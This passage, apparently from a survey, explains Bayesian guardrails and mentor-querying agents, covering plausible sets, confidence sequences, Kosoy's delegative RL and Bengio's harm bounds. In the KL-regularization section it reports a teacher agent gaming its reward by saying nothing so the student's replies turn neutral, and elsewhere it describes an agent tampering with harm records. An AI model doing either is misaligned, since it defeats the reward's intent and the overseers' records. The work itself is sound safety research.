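As data arrive, the models in the plausible set converge to the truth in their predictions of what follows from the agent's own behavior. Cohen and Hutter prove that the query probability tends to zero, but they don't say how fast.

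Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. The event must be one that a program could detect within certain limits on time and memory, but the designer doesn't have to describe it. For any such event $E$, they prove that

$$\Pr(\text{the agent ever causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Here $\mu_E$ is a world-model identical to the true world until $E$ happens, after which it gives zero reward forever. Its prior probability is $w(\mu_E)$. If that probability is one in a million, the agent needs a $\beta$ of 0.99999999 to lower the bound to 1%.

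In the proof, $\mu_E$ makes the same predictions as the truth as long as $E$ hasn't happened, so data collected before $E$ can't lower its posterior weight relative to the truth's. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ probably stays in the plausible set. While it does, any policy that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or queries.

The protection therefore comes from false hypotheses, so the agent needs a hypothesis class rich enough to include a false model like $\mu_E$ for every catastrophe the designer wants to prevent. With the unanimity rule, by contrast, enlarging a class that already contains the truth leads to more queries without adding safety.

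The theorem covers only the first occurrence. If the mentor drives across an icy bridge and later earns some reward, that disproves the model in which crossing icy bridges ends all reward. The agent may then cross them itself, although a more specific event, such as crossing one at high speed, could still be unprecedented. The theorem also applies to good events, so the agent would probably leave the first use of a better treatment to its mentor.

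An agent that is cautious about new events can still act differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, in a world where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. However high $\beta$ is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

### Caution from a large imagined penalty

An agent can also avoid dangerous novelty while averaging over its posterior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for a reward of $-L$, a large loss it has never experienced. The agent maximizes its average expected reward and hands control to a mentor when that average falls to $-1$ or below.

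The value of $L$ works like a credibility threshold. Suppose the agent otherwise expects rewards of 1, and there is a probability $p$ that it will immediately start receiving $-L$ forever. Its expected reward is $(1-p) - pL$, which reaches $-1$ when

$$p = \frac{2}{L+1}.$$

With $L = 1{,}999$, the agent hands over control when the probability of disaster reaches 0.1%.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a simple event ever happens, a mentor will be in control the first time. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they also give a rate at which the agent catches up with its best mentor. The agent does about as well as that mentor or better on all but a number of steps that grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

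A large penalty and a long planning horizon each weaken this guarantee. The bound on the agent's total squared shortfall includes the term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$. With $L = 1{,}999$, this term alone exceeds the greatest possible total until the agent has taken about $10^{22}$ steps.

The agent also hands control to the mentor at random. These handovers become rarer over time, but each lasts longer. If the agent plans about 100 steps ahead, the mentor still acts about 70% of the time after a million steps and 26% after a billion.

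### Acting with the minimum probability

The imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda doesn't use rewards. It tries to act as its mentor would, including when the mentor's choices are partly random. For each action $a$, it finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the plausible set assigns to the mentor's taking it. The learner takes the action with that probability, and queries with whatever probability is left over:

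$$\Pr(\text{take } a \text{ without asking}) = \min_{h \text{ in the set}} h(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{h \text{ in the set}} h(a).$$

Here $h(a)$ is the mentor's probability of choosing $a$ under hypothesis $h$, and $\theta$ is the query probability. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a doctor approves a request 70% of the time and another predicts 50%. The learner then approves with probability 50%, refuses with probability 30%, and asks with the remaining 20%. If every hypothesis predicts a single action with certainty, this method becomes the unanimity rule applied to the plausible set.

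As long as the true policy stays in the plausible set, which is very likely if $\alpha$ is small enough, the learner's probability of taking an action without asking is never higher than the mentor's probability of taking it. The mentor may also choose that action when the learner asks, so the total probability of the action on any step is at most $1+\theta$ times the mentor's. This factor is never more than 2, but the factors from each step can multiply over a long run.

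Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The mentor includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Three clients and four features give the learner 12 probabilities to learn, so there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ hypotheses. A client leaves if the recommendations make some other set of preferences more than 100 times as likely as the true one.

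With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the learner averaged about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. It queried on 1.5% of all steps and about 4% of the requests for recommendations. On most steps there is no request, so the learner has nothing to ask.

These results are encouraging, but 20 runs with three clients each can't rule out a loss rate of a few percent per client. The true policy was also certain to be in the class.

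A small $\alpha$ made the learner very cautious. After 1,000 steps in one run, nearly all the posterior probability was on a hypothesis that gave one recommendation a 22% chance. The learner still used 11%, because its plausible set contained a very improbable hypothesis that gave the lower figure.

The theoretical bound on queries is far weaker than the test result. Cohen and colleagues prove that

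$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the prior probability of the mentor's true policy. For the travel agency, the right-hand side is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. The bound does show that the query rate eventually falls to zero, but the total number of queries may still be infinite. For example, a query probability of $t^{-0.4}$ satisfies it and leads to about 6,600 queries in the first million steps.

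They also prove that an event that would be unlikely if the mentor always acted remains unlikely when the learner takes over. This bound is just as loose. With the travel agency's settings, it limits the probability of an event over the whole run only if the mentor's chance of causing it is below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$.

### What an optimizer does with an average

Developers often train a language model to maximize a reward while penalizing its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an imitator of human behavior. If the imitator assigns some behavior a probability of $q$, a model that always behaves that way has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/q)$ from the imitator, which is about 10 nats when $q$ is 1 in 22,000.

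Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that an imitator that averages over its posterior is a weak safeguard here. In an unfamiliar situation, it has to give some probability to many things that the people it imitates would never do, especially if those things follow a simple pattern. The optimizer is penalized for starting such a pattern but can then continue it with little further penalty, because the imitator now expects it.

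In the experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played a teacher. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. With a KL budget of 20 units per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. This led the student to send empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned the agent half the maximum reward. When GPT-3.5 compared the agent's transcripts with those of the original model, it preferred the agent's only 11% of the time.

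The proposed alternative is to use the minimum probability that any hypothesis in the plausible set gives an action. If that minimum is zero, the penalty for taking the action is infinite and exceeds any finite budget. Sometimes this rules out every action, so the agent has to query. The experiment tested only the weakness of the ordinary constraint, and used an imitator that wasn't explicitly Bayesian.

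### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, combines a credibility threshold with the unanimity rule. Each of the agent's $N$ hypotheses describes both the world and the mentor, and all start with the same probability. The agent then does the following:

1. At regular intervals, draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior and follow the best policy for it.
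2. Before each action, check whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking it. If not, query.
3. Update the posterior, and permanently discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below $\eta$.

Discarding hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks instead of asking about every remote possibility. In the earlier example with the fatal action, an $\eta$ of 5% removes the third hypothesis and lets the agent act, while 1% keeps it and makes the agent ask.

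Kosoy assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state must take a best action with probability above some minimum $\epsilon$. A mentor who picks at random among safe actions would qualify.

The safety assumption is demanding, since even a good driver occasionally runs a red light. The agent checks only whether the mentor might take an action, so running red lights counts as safe under a hypothesis that gives it a one in a million chance. The imitation learner with the minimum rule handles this better, because if it keeps the true policy in its set, its rate of running red lights without asking is no higher than the driver's rate of running them.

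Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the agent plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. For planning horizons that are long enough, and whichever hypothesis is true,

$$\text{regret} \le C\left(N^6 \ln N \left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|A|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\,(1-\gamma)\right)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\bar{t}$ measures how costly recoverable errors can be. The corresponding limit on queries grows only as the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 16 times as long about doubles it.

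With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon = 10\%$ and a horizon of a million steps, the regret bound is 2.3 even if $C = 1$ and $\bar{t} = 0$. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a horizon of about 280 billion steps.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, describes two related results in *New paper* (2019). Under certain assumptions, the agent never lets anyone tamper with its rewards or its mentor's advice. In another variant, it can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor couldn't have mitigated alone.

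The regret bound is large partly because it must hold for every hypothesis. Kosoy first bounds the average regret over all $N$ hypotheses, which is a Bayesian guarantee with a uniform prior. The regret under any one hypothesis is at most $N$ times the average, so multiplying the bound by $N$ gives a worst-case guarantee. With ten hypotheses this makes the bound ten times as large, but with the travel agency's 531,441 it would make the bound too large to be useful for almost any average.

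## Making a posterior rule hold whatever the truth is

Kosoy turns an average over $N$ equally weighted hypotheses into a worst-case guarantee by multiplying it by $N$. A similar step works for any prior. If $e(h)$ is the learner's chance of error when hypothesis $h$ is true, the prior-averaged error $e$ is a sum of non-negative terms, so no single term can exceed it:

$$e = \sum_h p(h)\,e(h) \;\ge\; p(i)\,e(i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e(i) \le \frac{e}{p(i)}.$$

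In the example with ten hypotheses, the average error was 1% and the tenth hypothesis had a prior of 1%. The bound on the error under that hypothesis was therefore 100%, which was also the actual error.

This bound gets worse as the run gets longer. Suppose a learner has 100 equally probable hypotheses and should have at most a 5% chance of error whichever is true. By this argument, its chance of error, averaged over the hypotheses, has to be at most 0.05%. A credibility threshold of 0.05% achieves this for one decision. Over 1,000 decisions, however, the average chance of an error could reach 50%, and dividing that by 1% gives a useless bound. The designer would need a threshold of 0.00005% for 1,000 decisions and a lower one for longer runs.

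A threshold of 0.05% is low enough for a run of any length. The proof depends on how the posterior of the true hypothesis changes over time.

### A floor under the truth's posterior

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, track the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior. Let $w_h$ be the current posterior of hypothesis $h$, and let $h(z)$ be the probability it gives to the next observation being $z$. If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, its inverse posterior is now $1/w_{h^*}$. Once the learner observes $z$, Bayes' rule changes this to

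$$\frac{\sum_h w_h\,h(z)}{w_{h^*}\,h^*(z)}.$$

Since $z$ occurs with probability $h^*(z)$, the expected new value is

$$\sum_z h^*(z)\,\frac{\sum_h w_h\,h(z)}{w_{h^*}\,h^*(z)} \;=\; \frac{1}{w_{h^*}}\sum_h w_h \sum_z h(z) \;=\; \frac{1}{w_{h^*}}.$$

The factor $h^*(z)$ cancels, and the probabilities under each hypothesis add up to 1, so the expected new value equals the old one, or is lower if the truth rules out some observations that other hypotheses allow. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value a supermartingale.

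The coffee robot, for example, started with even odds on whether the mentor protects ornaments. If the mentor does, the inverse posterior of the true hypothesis starts at 2. The mentor then steers round the jug with probability 0.9, which lowers the inverse posterior to 4/3, or doesn't with probability 0.1, which raises it to 8. The average is still $0.9 \times \tfrac43 + 0.1 \times 8 = 2$.

A supermartingale that can't go below zero is unlikely ever to grow large. With 100 equally probable hypotheses, the inverse posterior of the truth starts at 100. Imagine buying it like a share at that price and selling if it ever reaches 2,000. If the chance of reaching 2,000 were more than 5%, the buyer would expect to get back more than 100, which is impossible for something whose expected value never rises. So there is at least a 95% chance that the truth's posterior always stays above 1/2,000, or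 0.0005. In general, by a 1939 inequality of Ville's,

$$\Pr\big(p(h^* \mid D_t) \ge \delta\,p(h^*) \text{ at every step } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

This is why the threshold of 0.05% works for any number of steps. If an action is wrong under the true hypothesis, the posterior probability of error is at least the posterior probability of that hypothesis. So in at least 95% of runs, a learner that acts only when the posterior probability of error is below 0.05% never acts wrongly.

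The proof requires the true hypothesis to have a positive prior, but it doesn't require independent or exchangeable data. An adversary can choose the situations, and the learner can decide when to query based on what it has seen. The floor still holds if the mentor speaks only when asked and the learner updates only on those answers.

Bengio and colleagues also show that the floor can't be much higher in general. Suppose the truth has a prior of 1% and its only rival has 99%. The rival gives a 100% chance that the mentor's first answer is yes, while the truth gives a 5% chance. After that, their predictions are identical. In the 5% of runs where the first answer is yes, the truth's posterior falls to 0.0505% and stays there, and the learner can't tell from later data that it is in one of these runs.

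### Keeping the truth in the plausible set

The plausible set of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda contains every hypothesis with a posterior of at least $\alpha$. They bound the chance that the truth, $h^*$, ever drops out of the set by $\alpha/p(h^*)$. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta\,p(h^*)$, the set therefore contains the truth at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$.

For the travel agency, with 531,441 equally probable hypotheses and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, that chance is at most one in 188 million. An $\alpha$ almost two million times as large would have kept it to at most 1%, so the simulated learner was far more cautious than this guarantee required.

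The same argument works for Cohen and Hutter's set, which contains the most probable hypotheses up to a total of $\beta$. The hypotheses left out have a total posterior below $1-\beta$, so with 100 equally probable hypotheses, $\beta = 0.9995$ keeps the truth in the set with 95% probability.

If the priors are unequal, a fixed $\alpha$ protects some possible truths better than others. For $\alpha = 0.0001$:

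| Prior of the true hypothesis | Chance that it ever leaves the set |
|---|---|
| 10% | At most 0.1% |
| 1% | At most 1% |
| 0.1% | At most 10% |
| 0.01% | No guarantee |

The guarantee is still frequentist, because it holds for each hypothesis separately, but it is weakest for the hypotheses the designer thought least likely. To choose $\alpha$, the designer needs a lower bound on the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on estimating it.

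As a partial remedy, they suggest starting with a series of queries and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half the hypotheses confidently predict a different answer from the mentor's each time, the truth's posterior roughly doubles with each query. Ten such queries would raise it about a thousandfold, which allows an $\alpha$ a thousand times as large. This helps little if each answer refutes only one hypothesis, as with the 20-bit exception.

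### Bounding the chance of harm

So far an error has been all or nothing, but many actions carry some risk of harm even when the learner knows the truth. Bengio and colleagues have each hypothesis give a probability of harm for every action the learner might take. When the truth is in the plausible set, the highest of these probabilities can't be lower than the true one. So if $\alpha < \delta\,p(h^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

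$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid h^*) \;\le\; \max_{h \text{ in the set}} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid h).$$

They use this as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if the right-hand side exceeds a limit $C$. A learner with a mentor can ask the mentor instead of blocking the action.

They also prove a weaker bound that needs no plausible set:

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid h^*) \;\le\; \max_{h} \frac{p(h \mid D)\,\Pr(\text{harm} \mid h)}{\delta\,p(h^*)}.$$

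The truth is one of the hypotheses in this maximum, and its posterior is probably at least the denominator. But the denominator is usually so small that the bound is useless. Suppose 100 hypotheses started with equal priors, and only three still have a noticeable posterior:

| Posterior | Chance that the action does harm | In the set with $\alpha = 0.0004$? |
|---|---|---|
| 98.99% | 0.1% | Yes |
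| 1% | 40% | Yes |
| 0.01% | 100% | No |

The posterior average is about 0.5%. With $\delta = 5\%$, the bound from the plausible set is 40%, and the weaker bound is 800%. A learner with a limit of 1% would act if it used the average but ask its mentor if it used either bound.

Small permitted risks also add up. The truth may leave the set with probability at most $\delta$, and each action that passes the check may still do harm with probability up to $C$, so the total risk over $T$ actions is at most $\delta + TC$. The designer could keep this to 2% over 1,000 actions by setting $\delta$ to 1% and $C$ to 0.001%.

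Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a different kind of guarantee for a guardrail. They argue that, under certain assumptions about training, a predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior is unlikely to be dangerous, but they judge danger by the posterior and exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. If the posterior comes from a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, the floor converts a limit on the posterior probability of harm into a limit on the true probability. With 100 equally probable hypotheses and $\delta = 5\%$, the true probability of harm is at most 2,000 times the posterior average, so a posterior average of 0.001% limits the true probability to 2%.

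The records of past harm may be unreliable. Suppose one hypothesis describes when harm occurs and another describes when the records show harm. While the records are accurate, both make the same predictions, so data can't distinguish them. If the agent tampers with the records, later data will match the second hypothesis and count against the first. Bengio and colleagues point out that, until the agent tampers, a small enough $\alpha$ very probably keeps both in the set. If tampering is a harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

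### The result for independent data

Bengio and colleagues prove another bound for observations drawn independently from one distribution. If no two hypotheses describe the same distribution, the true hypothesis's posterior tends to 1. The guardrail then needs only one hypothesis, the one with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. After some number of observations $N$, the probability of harm under this hypothesis is never lower than the true probability. By then the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, so another hypothesis can have a higher product only if its probability of harm is higher.

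The designer doesn't have to choose $\alpha$ or estimate the truth's prior, but nobody knows how large $N$ is. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a rare condition, and a drug always harms these patients. The true hypothesis has a posterior of 1%, and a rival hypothesis has 99%. Under the rival, these patients' chance of harm is 2%, and its other predictions are the same. The posterior times the chance of harm is 0.01 for the truth and 0.0198 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate. The learner will see 10,000 patients on average before it meets one whose outcome could correct this, and it may harm that patient.

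The bound from the plausible set correctly gives 100% from the start, provided $\alpha$ is small enough to keep the truth in the set. It also holds when the learner's actions change what it observes, which the independence assumption generally rules out.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and has to learn their average rewards. Each of the 10 arms has 10 yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. The $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists all have the same prior probability. Each reward also includes random noise with a variance of 1.

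If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. This level is the best arm's mean reward, averaged over many random versions of the problem. The arms with the highest rewards therefore tend to be the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail blocks every arm.

They ran 10,000 episodes with four guardrails and several values of the limit $C$. One guardrail used the true probability of an explosion, which would not normally be available. The other three used the posterior average, the plausible set and the rule for independent data, respectively.

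| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | Almost none at low limits, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average when the limit is high |
| Posterior average | None at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true probability at higher limits |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost every arm |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but early deaths start to reduce it at a limit of 10% |
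| Rule for independent data | Similar to the plausible set with a low $\alpha$ | Similar to the plausible set with a low $\alpha$ |

A 10% limit on the risk of each step isn't safe, even if the agent knows the risks exactly. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death on each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying.

With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the plausible set performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. But this comparison favors the average, because the true list came from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, which made the posterior average exactly calibrated. The plausible set is meant to protect against a particular truth for which the average is badly wrong, and the experiment didn't test such truths separately.

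The theory guarantees that the plausible set's estimate is high enough with a probability of at least $1 - 1024\alpha$. A 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005, and the bound is negative when $\alpha$ is above 0.001. In a separate test without deaths or blocked actions, the estimate was high enough far more often than the bound required when $\alpha$ was large. But for actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, much as a conformal rule can do well overall because of easy patients while always getting one group wrong.

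One open question in Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* is how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. The paper suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior could help. The bandit agent had no mentor, so excessive caution reduced its reward. A learner with a mentor would have queried the mentor more often instead.

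### Comparing each posterior with its own prior

The designer can avoid guessing the truth's prior by giving each hypothesis its own threshold. The learner keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is more than $\delta$ times its prior:

$$C_t = \left\{h : \frac{p(h \mid D_t)}{p(h)} > \delta\right\}.$$

The floor already compares the truth's posterior with the truth's own prior, so whichever hypothesis is true stays in this set at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. Statisticians call a series of sets with this guarantee a confidence sequence. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) proves the guarantee for any prior that gives every hypothesis some weight. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that this construction turns any Bayesian model that includes the truth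 into a frequentist procedure.

A confidence set of this kind can differ from a Bayesian credible set. In the example with three remaining hypotheses, the most probable one forms a 95% credible set by itself. The 95% confidence set also includes the second hypothesis, because that hypothesis's posterior still equals its prior of 1%. The learner therefore can't ignore the 40% chance of harm that the second hypothesis predicts.

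The confidence set also meets the Bayesian guarantee that its posterior probability is at least $1-\delta$ for the data actually seen. Every hypothesis outside the set has a posterior of at most $\delta$ times its prior, so together these hypotheses have a posterior of at most $\delta$. The set also contains the truth in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of runs.

A bad prior makes the set larger but doesn't reduce its coverage. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas draw balls from an urn with 650 green and 350 red balls, without putting them back. In one example, they could conclude with 95% confidence after 61 draws that most of the balls were green. A prior concentrated near the right number gave narrower sets, and one that put almost no weight there gave wider sets with the same guarantee. They recommend a uniform prior when the user has no idea of the answer.

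The learner can also discard a hypothesis permanently as soon as it leaves the set. The guarantee covers all steps at once, so permanent removal doesn't increase the chance of excluding the true hypothesis.

For a learner with a mentor, a low prior on the truth therefore leads to more queries instead of a weaker guarantee. False hypotheses stay in the set longer, and the learner has to keep asking while the hypotheses in the set imply different actions.

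When hypotheses make very different predictions, the learner can separate them quickly. Suppose one predicts that the doctor approves a request 90% of the time and the other predicts 10%, with equal priors. Each approval multiplies the odds in favor of the first by nine, and each refusal divides them by nine. With $\delta = 5\%$, the learner drops a hypothesis when its posterior falls below 2.5%, which happens once approvals outnumber refusals by two, or the reverse. If one of the two hypotheses is true, this takes 2.4 queries on average, with a 1.2% chance of dropping the true one. Li and colleagues' bound for the same case was 52 queries, because their method compares the hypotheses after a number of answers fixed in advance.

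A frequentist can build a similar set without a prior by comparing each of $N$ hypotheses with the one that fits the data best. The learner drops a hypothesis only when its likelihood (the probability it gives to the data) is below $\delta/N$ times the best one's. The factor of $1/N$ allows for choosing the best hypothesis after seeing the data. With 100 hypotheses and $\delta = 5\%$, the cut-off is 1/2,000 of the best likelihood. Kirschner and colleagues show that the Bayesian set with a uniform prior is never larger than this one. The Bayesian cut-off is $\delta$ times the average likelihood. If 50 of the 100 hypotheses fit equally well and the rest fit very badly, the average is about half the best likelihood, so the cut-off is about 1/40 of the best.

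The Bayesian set can be too large if the class of hypotheses is very rich. Any hypothesis that has made the same predictions as the truth also has the same ratio of posterior to prior, so it is in the set whenever the truth is. If the class includes every computer program, some program always matches the past and recommends a different action now. The learner would then query on every step as long as the truth remained in the set. A fixed $\alpha$ avoids this because it leaves at most $1/\alpha$ hypotheses in the set, but it may exclude the truth if its prior is too low.

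### A Bayesian learner that knows what it knows

The floor also leads to a Bayesian learner that meets the KWIK conditions, which limit the number of queries and require that, with high probability, every prediction in the run is accurate. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) starts with the Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. A classic theorem shows that the mixture's total expected error over an infinite run, measured by KL divergence from the truth's predictions, is at most $\ln(1/p(h^*))$, or 4.6 nats if the truth's prior $p(h^*)$ is 1%.

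However, the learner doesn't know when these errors will occur. If the tenth hypothesis is true, the mentor would choose action B, which the mixture gives a probability of 1%. The KL divergence for this decision is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, so a single fatal error can use up the whole allowance.

Lattimore and colleagues therefore bound the current error using quantities the learner can calculate. With $K$ equally probable hypotheses, their learner does the following at each step:

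1. Keep only the hypotheses whose posterior has never fallen below $\delta$ times their prior.
2. For each one, calculate the squared Hellinger distance between its predictions and those of the mixture $m$, which is $\sum_z \big(\sqrt{h(z)} - \sqrt{m(z)}\big)^2$.
3. If the largest distance is at most $\epsilon$, predict with the mixture. Otherwise, query.

The truth is probably among these hypotheses. If it is, the mixture is no further from the truth than from the furthest hypothesis. Suppose one remaining hypothesis predicts that the doctor approves a request 90% of the time and the mixture predicts 70%. The squared distance between them is 0.066, so a learner with $\epsilon = 0.01$ asks. When this learner doesn't ask, its predicted probabilities are within 10 percentage points of the true ones, provided the truth is among the remaining hypotheses.

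They prove that the number of queries is at most about

$$\frac{K}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{K}{\delta},$$

up to a constant factor. With 100 hypotheses, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this is about 76,000. In the proof, the distances add up to a limited total over the whole run, and each query uses up more than $\epsilon$ of it. The bound grows slightly faster than in proportion to $K$. Lattimore and colleagues point out that this worst case arises only when one hypothesis at a time differs from the mixture, much as with the 20-bit exception.

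This matched the best bound known at the time. The learner can discard a hypothesis as soon as it becomes implausible, whereas the earlier method waited for a fixed number of informative observations before discarding any. Lattimore and colleagues suspect their learner needs fewer queries in practice. However, it sees the outcome even when it doesn't query, which isn't possible with a mentor who speaks only when asked.

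The prior affects the query bounds of other Bayesian learners very differently. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent defers to a mentor for safety on an expected total of at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{p(h^*)}$$

steps, where $L$ is the size of the imagined penalty and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. With $L = 1{,}999$, a horizon of 100 steps and a prior of one in a million, this is about 2.8 million steps. If the prior is a thousand times smaller, the bound rises only to 4.1 million. These figures don't include the handovers the agent makes at random to learn from its mentors.

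The same change multiplies Cohen and colleagues' bound on the sum of the imitation learner's cubed query probabilities by about a trillion, because $\alpha$ has to fall along with the prior. They call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

### When the prior drops out

If the mentor's answers are noise-free and the class is finite, the plausible set can be exactly the surviving set of the unanimity rule. Each answer reduces the posterior of every hypothesis that predicted something else to zero. Bayes' rule then divides the priors of the survivors by their total:

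$$p(h \mid D) = \frac{p(h)}{\sum_{\text{survivors } h'} p(h')} \ge p(h).$$

A survivor's posterior is therefore never below its prior. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest prior in the class, the plausible set includes every survivor and excludes every refuted hypothesis. A learner that acts only when all plausible hypotheses agree then makes the same decisions as the unanimity rule, regardless of the prior. The truth always stays in the set, so the chance of failure is zero instead of $\delta$.

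Removing the prior's influence matters most when the prior is badly wrong. Suppose the hospital's system from the earlier example assigns a prior of 96.5% to a dose limit of 8 units and 0.5% to each limit from 1 to 7. The true limit is again 6, and the requests are for 5, 3, 7, 8 and 6 units. With $\alpha = 0.5\%$, the system makes the same three queries as the unanimity rule and no errors. A system that averages over its posterior with a 5% credibility threshold never asks, because it never calculates more than a 3.5% chance that giving the dose is wrong. It gives the 7 and 8 units, which the doctor would have withheld.

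It is simpler still to define the set by the ratio of each hypothesis's posterior to its own prior. This ratio is at least 1 for every surviving hypothesis and 0 for every refuted one, so any $\delta$ between 0 and 1 gives the surviving set. The designer doesn't need to know the smallest prior, and the class can be countably infinite.

With noisy answers, the prior matters again because it affects how much evidence the learner needs to remove a false hypothesis. If the designer lowers $\alpha$ by a factor of 1,000 to protect a truth with a lower prior probability, the learner needs about four more answers to remove a hypothesis that predicts 10% approval when the true rate is 90%. The learner needs about 35,000 more if the hypothesis predicts 51% and the true rate is 50%.

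## Choosing the prior or the hypothesis class, and what happens when it is wrong

Before a learner sees any data, its designer has to choose a prior, a hypothesis class, a distance measure or a source of calibration cases. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that no method a computer can run avoids this choice. Every such method relies on assumptions that suit some situations and fail in others.

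### What a low prior on the truth costs

The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues considers only hypotheses with enough posterior probability, and $\alpha$ sets how much is enough. To keep the truth in this plausible set with 99% probability, the designer can set $\alpha$ to 1% of the truth's prior. With two possible actions, the costs are:

| Prior of the truth | $\alpha$ | Answers needed to drop one very wrong rival | Queries if each answer refutes one hypothesis | Proven limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities |
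|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10^{-4}$ | 9 | 99 | $5 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 0.0001 | $10^{-6}$ | 14 | 9,999 | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 0.000001 | $10^{-8}$ | 19 | 999,999 | $5 \times 10^{31}$ |

The rival in the third column starts with the rest of the prior and predicts that the doctor approves 10% of requests, when the true rate is 90%. With this rival, a much lower prior adds only ten answers on average. The fourth column assumes equal priors and noise-free answers, as in the 20-bit exception. The proven limit is too loose to predict the number of queries in any row.

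The learner also becomes more cautious. In the bottom row, a hypothesis with a posterior of one in 100 million can make it query.

The designer doesn't know the prior probability of the true hypothesis, since that would require knowing which hypothesis is true. Guessing too low leads to unnecessary queries, but guessing too high can be much worse. If the designer sets $\alpha$ to $10^{-4}$, but the true hypothesis has prior $10^{-6}$ and a single rival hypothesis has the remaining probability, then the plausible set contains only the rival and the learner never asks. Because the learner learns only from the mentor's answers, its posterior never changes, and it follows the wrong hypothesis forever.

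Comparing each hypothesis's posterior with its own prior would avoid this, because the truth would start in the set whatever its prior.

### Priors based on program length

A common proposal is to give simpler hypotheses higher priors. If each hypothesis is a computer program, the designer can halve its prior for every extra bit of length. Cohen and colleagues mention this option but point out that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that there are no clear criteria for choosing the language.

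If the mentor's policy takes 20 more bits to write in one language than in another, its prior is about a million times lower in the first. A prior of 0.01 would fall to about $10^{-8}$, below the bottom row of the table.

Translating a program from one general-purpose language to another need only add a limited amount to its length, because the new program can include an interpreter for the original language. But that limit depends on the pair of languages, and Sterkenburg notes that for any particular sequence, changing the language can change the length of the shortest program by any amount.

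In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) gives the example of a sequence that starts with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that switches to ones after the tenth. In a language with that switch built in, the second program could be shorter. So after ten approvals, two learners that both prefer simple hypotheses but use different languages may disagree about whether the doctor will approve the next request.

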